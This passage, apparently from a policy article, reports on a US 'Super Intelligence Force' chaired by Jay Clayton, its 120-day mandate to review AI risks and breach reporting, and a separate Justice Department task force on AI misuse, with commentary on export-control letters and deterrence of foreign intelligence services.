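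On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company disclosures and audits, but he has no background in the technology industry. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael's role may worry Anthropic, since the Pentagon gave the company the supply chain label.

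The force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, under which the force will review how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities". Better incident reports would help officials judge the next warning. But export-control law is one of those authorities, so the force could follow its charter and Commerce could still use the same kind of letter it used in June.

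On 5 November the Justice Department announced a separate task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. It will focus on people and states that misuse the technology, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecution may deter a criminal in South Korea or the United States, but is unlikely to deter a foreign military-intelligence service, the kind of user Lutnick named when he stopped the release.
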